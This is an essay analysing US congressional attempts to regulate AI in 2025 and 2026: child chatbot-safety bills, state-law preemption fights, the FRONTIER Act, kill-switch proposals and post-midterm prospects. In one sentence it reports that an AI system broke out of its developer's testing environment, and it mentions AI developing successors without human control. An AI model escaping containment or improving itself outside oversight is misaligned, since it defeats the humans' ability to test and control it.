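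Axios reported the main provisions correctly, but the later text broadens the crimes. The document described penalties for companies that knowingly offered minors AI companions producing sexual content. The U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act* (2026) extends this offense to all chatbots and to companies that recklessly disregard the risk. It also criminalizes offering a chatbot that encourages minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or attack others. Each offense carries a fine of up to $250,000.

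The U.S. Senate's entry for the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) lists Blumenthal as a sponsor alongside Hawley, with cosponsors ranging from Tom Cotton, a conservative Arkansas Republican, to Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026. Parents of children who had died or hurt themselves watched the vote, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley said the industry had lobbied hard against the bill at the last minute. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on May 11, although Steptoe's June tracker still listed it as only introduced.

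Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, took a different approach in the CHATBOT Act, which they introduced on April 28, 2026. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* reported that committee staff drew on recent hearings and advice from parents' advocates, and that AI companies had already seen the text. The U.S. Senate's *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026) would let parents use "family accounts" to limit the time a child spends with a chatbot, turn off its rewards and notifications, and read every conversation.

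| | GUARD Act, May 2026 text | CHATBOT Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Companion ban and age checks for AI companions; disclosures for all public chatbots | Services whose main function is a chatbot |
| Age checks | Required for every companion user | Not required; duties depend on what the company knows or should know |
| Under 13 | No companions | Family account only |
| Ages 13 to 17 | No companions | A parent's consent; family account optional |
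| Enforcers | US attorney general; state attorneys general can seek court orders | FTC and state attorneys general |

Suppose a 15-year-old downloads an app that acts as a devoted friend. Under the GUARD Act, the company would have to make him open an account and prove his age, for example with an identity document or through his phone's app store. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. The company would then have to refuse him, even if his parents would allow it. He could still use an ordinary chatbot for homework, but it would have to tell him at the start of each conversation that it was not human.

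The CHATBOT Act would not require companies to ask users their age. If a company knows that a user is a teenager, or the circumstances make it obvious, it would have to notify a parent and get consent before the user opens an account. The parent could then set up a family account and adjust the controls. If the parent consents but doesn't set one up, the company would have to lock the settings at their most protective level. If nothing suggests that the user is a teenager, the user would get a normal account.

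The CHATBOT Act would miss teenagers who hide their age, and it might not reach a companion inside a social network whose main function is something else. The GUARD Act would catch more of these teenagers, but it loosely defines a companion to include a chatbot that simulates "emotional interaction" and responds to a user's emotional disclosures, so a homework helper that comforted a bullied student might qualify. According to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*, civil liberties groups called the bill's language too broad.

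### The First Amendment problem

The First Amendment protects the right to receive lawful speech as well as the right to speak, and minors have much of that protection too. Courts have blocked many state laws on children's online safety for this reason. Committee staff told Axios they wanted the CHATBOT Act to survive a First Amendment challenge.

If courts treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech, the GUARD Act is the more vulnerable of the two bills to a constitutional challenge. It would keep minors from harmless conversations with AI companions as well as dangerous ones, and it would require adults to prove their age to use a companion. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding a Texas age-verification law helps the act less than Legis1, a legislative news service, suggested when it described the ruling as removing a major obstacle. The Texas law concerned pornography, which states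 may already keep from minors, while a companion can talk about almost anything. The act's criminal provisions are easier to defend because they target sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. A severability clause would preserve them if a court struck down the ban on minors using companions.

The CHATBOT Act avoids mandatory age checks and leaves the decision to parents, but it may still be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and doubted that a state could punish companies for giving children protected speech just because their parents might disapprove. A rule that bars teenagers from opening an account without a parent's consent could face the same objection.

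People also disagree about whether either approach would help families. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, favors parental controls and rejects bans and age verification as ideas that failed on social media. But Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objected to the parental controls in the Cruz-Schatz bill on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A parent who reads every conversation might notice a crisis in time, but a teenager who knows this may stop asking a chatbot about abuse at home.

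### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the CHATBOT Act by voice vote on August 5, 2026, and sent it to the full Senate. The bill would require companies to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene content or helping them commit suicide, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Cruz said companies would also have to refer suicidal children to crisis services and alert the parent if there was a family account.

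At the same markup, the committee approved Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would limit how long chatbots remember children's conversations. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that Cruz wanted to let parents allow a longer memory, since it could help a child learn a language. Cantwell thought unlimited memory was a risk to children.

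The committee also approved the Kids Online Safety Act, an older and broader bill. It would impose a duty of care on social networks, games and messaging apps, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to minors. They would also have to turn on protective settings for minors by default and offer a way to report harm. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Liu that the bill would let the government label protected speech as dangerous to minors. Supporters such as Cantwell argued that it would hold companies responsible for how they design their products.

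The Senate passed an earlier version of the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House. In March 2026, Axios reported that a House committee had approved a version that would not satisfy the Senate. The House passed its own children's safety package on June 29, and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) warned that differences with the Senate left the package's future unclear. The package would require chatbot providers to tell minors that they are talking to AI, a much lighter duty than either Senate bill would impose. At the August markup, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and a lead sponsor of the Senate version, called the House's Kids Online Safety Act "toothless". She said the Senate "cannot and will not accept" it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’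 Online Safety Bills*.

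## Why Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law

The House and Senate could not agree even on a children's safety law, which both parties wanted. Broader attempts to set a national AI policy have gone worse. The White House and members of Congress made five notable attempts between May 2025 and September 2026. In 2025 they twice tried to block state AI regulation without offering federal rules to replace it, and in 2026 they began to propose some federal rules.

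### The 2025 budget bill

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have freed developers from state rules without giving anything to people who wanted AI regulated. Republicans used a budget bill because a procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass one by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans had 53.

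The Byrd Rule limits what a reconciliation bill can include. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or that changes them only as a side effect. If the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser, agrees with the objection, the provision comes out unless 60 senators vote to keep it. A ban on state AI laws alone would probably have failed this test, so Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband grants. A state that regulated AI would then risk losing money.

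On June 23, Axios (2025) reported that the parliamentarian had approved the provision. The new text, which Curi had seen, called the ban a "temporary pause" instead of a moratorium, but it would still last ten years. The money probably mattered more to the approval than the new name. Official estimates now showed that parts of the section had a small effect on the budget, and sources said that $25 million for AI infrastructure contracts had helped.

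The bill added $500 million in grants, but states may have stood to lose access to much more. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said the administration could withhold money from the whole $42 billion broadband program until states agreed to the pause. Democratic committee staff interpreted the text the same way. Both Calidas and the staff opposed the pause, and Cruz's office did not respond to Axios, so readers had no competing interpretation.

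The next day, Axios (2025) reported that the provision divided Republicans. Cruz and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wanted it. Senator Marsha Blackburn opposed it because she wanted Tennessee to be able to protect its musicians from AI imitations. Josh Hawley, the House Freedom Caucus and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, also opposed it. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, feared losing state laws meant to stop technology companies from censoring conservatives. Vice President JD Vance said he could "go both ways" and predicted that the provision would not survive.

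Blackburn and Cruz then negotiated a compromise that would have halved the pause to five years, but it lasted only about a day. By the evening of June 30, Blackburn was sponsoring an amendment to remove the provision, with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 before dawn, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the moratorium. The count overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once he had lost.

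### The defense bill and the executive order

House Republican leaders tried again that November, this time through the annual defense bill, two Republican aides told Curi and Gold. Multiple sources told Axios that an executive order against state AI laws was likely to be delayed, and Trump's allies in Congress felt pressure to act first. One circulating draft copied California's law on frontier models, which requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. That would have given Democrats a federal safety rule in return for preemption. The proposal that lawmakers finally rejected had no federal rules.

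Because the defense bill had to pass and needed Democratic votes in the Senate, its managers had a strong reason to keep out anything that might sink it. Axios reported that Massachusetts Democrats Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren urged their colleagues to oppose the bill if it contained a moratorium, and told them they had "direct control" over the outcome. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption.

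Three sources then told Axios (2025) that the executive order was under consideration again, and Trump signed one on December 11. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still has to persuade judges to block the laws or pressure state legislators to back down. The order also required White House advisers to write recommendations for a federal law that would override the states' laws.

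### The White House framework of March 2026

Those recommendations reached Congress on March 20, 2026. Gold and Curi reported in their Axios (2026) newsletter that the recommendations paired preemption with what Sacks called "the four C's": child safety, communities, creators and censorship. The White House asked Congress to address AI replicas of people and to protect households from the cost of powering data centers. Developers would also get "regulatory sandboxes", where they could experiment under relaxed rules.

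The framework was a list of ideas, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee would have to turn into a bill. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said he wanted Congress to send Trump a bill that year. But the plan relied on children's safety bills to attract votes for preemption, and the two chambers disagreed about those bills.

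Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* described the Republican disagreements a week later. A Los Angeles court had just found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive. Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant" and wanted Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors. Kat Cammack, a House Republican from Florida, did not consider it a "bombshell". Some Republicans wanted to hold platforms liable for harm, while others preferred transparency rules and parental controls. They also disagreed over whether Congress should protect artists whose work AI companies use for training, a question the White House wanted to leave to the courts. No Republican in the story rejected a national framework, but they disagreed about what it should include, and by June the White House was still negotiating the contents of a bill.

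### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with three sponsors from each party. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* reported that the draft would preempt for three years state laws on how companies develop AI models. In exchange, "large frontier developers" would have to write and follow plans for managing risks before releasing new models, and report critical safety incidents to CAISI, the Commerce Department's office for AI testing. CAISI would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

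Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Their plans would have to cover any "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

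The draft would still let states regulate how people use AI, but it would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. The draft itself did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. The line between development and use is also not always clear. If a state banned chatbots from encouraging self-harm, the law would govern a product in use, but a company that had to retrain its model to comply could argue that the state was regulating development.

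Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, but the rejection can't have been unanimous, since three of them were sponsors.

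On June 9, Gold and Curi reported in Axios (2026) that the White House was negotiating legislation to override state AI laws in exchange for supporting measures to protect children and combat deepfakes. This bargain was far from the one Obernolte and Trahan offered, which included rules for the developers themselves. The White House, which Axios described as skeptical of strict requirements on companies, instead offered action on harms that mostly concern other people's use of AI.

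Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the safety part of their draft and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would preempt less state law than the draft and require independent audits of the largest developers. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and sponsor, pointed out in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Trahan's office, that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

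The changes won over some critics. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a collection of endorsements from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI calling the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute still worried that the bill might cancel state laws before their federal replacements were ready, leaving developers subject to neither. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, but considered passing it "a pretty heavy lift". Because the endorsements came from researchers and advocates and were chosen by Trahan's office, they are poor evidence of how many members of Congress would vote for the bill.

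### The Senate in September 2026

In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products might threaten human survival. The warnings and the summer's incidents revived several proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their testing bill, and Ted Lieu promoted a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems.

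Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, also had a kill switch bill. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, a Semafor story (Everett and Gold, 2026), reported that he would try to pass it faster by seeking unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. He didn't know whether anyone would. Companies, not the government, would control the switch, a concession to members who distrust federal power. Kennedy thought a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

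Safety advocates wanted much more. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many allied groups asked for mandatory government standards and independent audits, with states free to go further. The groups welcomed AI companies' recent voluntary commitments to be more open about their models, but objected that these would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

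Trump's opposition made a deal on those terms unlikely, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive. The House was about to leave until after Election Day and Johnson was unwilling to act first, so even a bill that passed the Senate unanimously had almost no chance of becoming law before the election.

### A national standard or state laws

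Supporters of preemption argue that developers release the same model in every state, so if each state sets its own rules for building it, the strictest rules effectively apply nationwide. In an op-ed, the sponsors of the Great American AI Act also warned that under state-by-state regulation, protections would "exist only in a handful of states". They argued that one federal standard would protect people everywhere and spare companies from "dozens of different legal regimes".

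Small companies with few lawyers have the most trouble keeping up with many sets of rules. But this does little to justify preempting state laws on frontier models, because those laws, like the FRONTIER Act, are aimed at large developers. The state laws are also similar. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Some of the similarity is deliberate. Gold reported in March 2026 that nine Democratic legislators from seven states were sharing bill language in a private group chat. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who founded it, said that any differences between states "should be intentional".

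Representative Deborah Ross defended state laws in an interview with Curi that month. She said the Constitution "reserves a lot of power to the states" over matters such as public safety, which she thought covered deepfakes, election interference and AI in mental health care. Her argument is more persuasive as a reason for Congress to hold back than as a claim that it legally must, since Congress can override many state laws when it regulates interstate commerce. Ross also said states had "a tremendous amount of common ground" and named Utah and Alabama, both Republican-led. This weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, but it also suggests that a national standard should be possible.

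Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general, accepted that a patchwork of state laws could hurt small companies, but argued in a June 2025 interview with Gold that the alternative was "the overwhelming likelihood of nothing". He said that while he was in Congress, House majority leaders had made it known that they would block every AI bill. His argument was strong against the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state laws without replacing them, but it is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would impose federal duties. A federal law could still fall behind the technology, however, and states that had lost the power to act could not fill the gaps.

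Congress could instead set minimum standards and let states add to them. This would guarantee some protection everywhere, but companies would still face different rules in different states, so they would have little reason to support a federal law.

### Which explanations fit

Disagreement over preemption accounts for both defeats in 2025 and much of the resistance to the June 2026 draft. Some critics softened when Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption and strengthened the audits, which suggests they objected more to a weak national standard than to having one at all. But this disagreement doesn't explain why Kennedy thought his modest bill was the only one with a chance in September.

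Divisions among Republicans mattered most in the budget bill. Republicans could have passed the moratorium without Democratic votes, but all 47 Democrats opposed it, so four Republican defectors were enough to remove it. Divisions also helped keep preemption out of the defense bill and slowed the White House framework. The Great American AI Act had equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors, and much of the early criticism of it came from safety groups that wanted stronger rules.

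The White House wanted preemption both times in 2025 and lost, so its resistance to regulation doesn't explain those failures. That resistance better explains 2026, when the proposals would have bound developers. Without Trump's support, a sponsor needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Yet the administration was willing to restrict companies itself. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, which Axios (2026) described as "effectively creating a licensing regime". The White House seems to have objected more to permanent duties written by Congress than to government power over AI.

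Industry influence is harder to assess. Gold and Curi called preemption a top priority of the technology industry, but Congress refused it twice. Lobbying therefore better explains why the idea kept coming back than why it failed. Companies can also weaken a bill that they publicly support. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. The draft shows what Anthropic wanted, but it doesn't show that any member of Congress changed position because of it.

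Campaign money may also have influenced Congress, but none of the reporting on these five attempts traces a particular vote or dropped provision to spending by the super PAC Leading the Future. The group started with more than $100 million in pledges in August 2025, after the moratorium had failed. By March 2026, Axios was reporting that AI super PACs were spending record amounts against state candidates who favored tougher rules. Members of Congress could reasonably have taken this as a warning, though advocates of regulation were also buying advertisements.

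The election calendar probably made it easier for leaders to postpone a difficult bill in 2026 that many of them did not want anyway, but it had nothing to do with the failures of 2025. By June 18, 2026, Axios was describing Congress as "frozen on AI as midterms loom", and in September the approaching recess left almost no time. The House still found time to pass bills its leaders wanted, including its children's safety package in late June and its data center bill in mid-September.

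### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control on January 3, 2027. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the results don't show how many voters cared about the safety of AI models and how many about their electricity bills.

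The new majority will have to choose between approaches to preemption. On November 19, California Democrat Sara Jacobs, Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would be "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors were still writing the bill's text. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

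AI has become an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader between Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. They were still courting newly elected senators on November 26 (Touchberry, 2026, *Schumer and Van Hollen court the freshman vote in feud for*). A week earlier, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both asking for a "day-one plan" on AI regulation. In the letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he proposed a select committee on AI and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors without human control.

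Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona made a similar request and wanted hearings on national security, jobs and the risks to children (Office of Senator Gallego). Lieu has privately pitched a House select committee to Democratic leaders. Existing committees resisted Obernolte's version in 2025 and may do so again. Hickok and Rotenberg, who lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, want the Senate to work in public this time. They blame Schumer for keeping much of its AI work behind closed doors in 2023.

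Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. They would still need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 required for most bills, and then either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Investigations face neither obstacle, because the majority party controls the committees' subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, has already promised an investigation into Nvidia and the Commerce Department.
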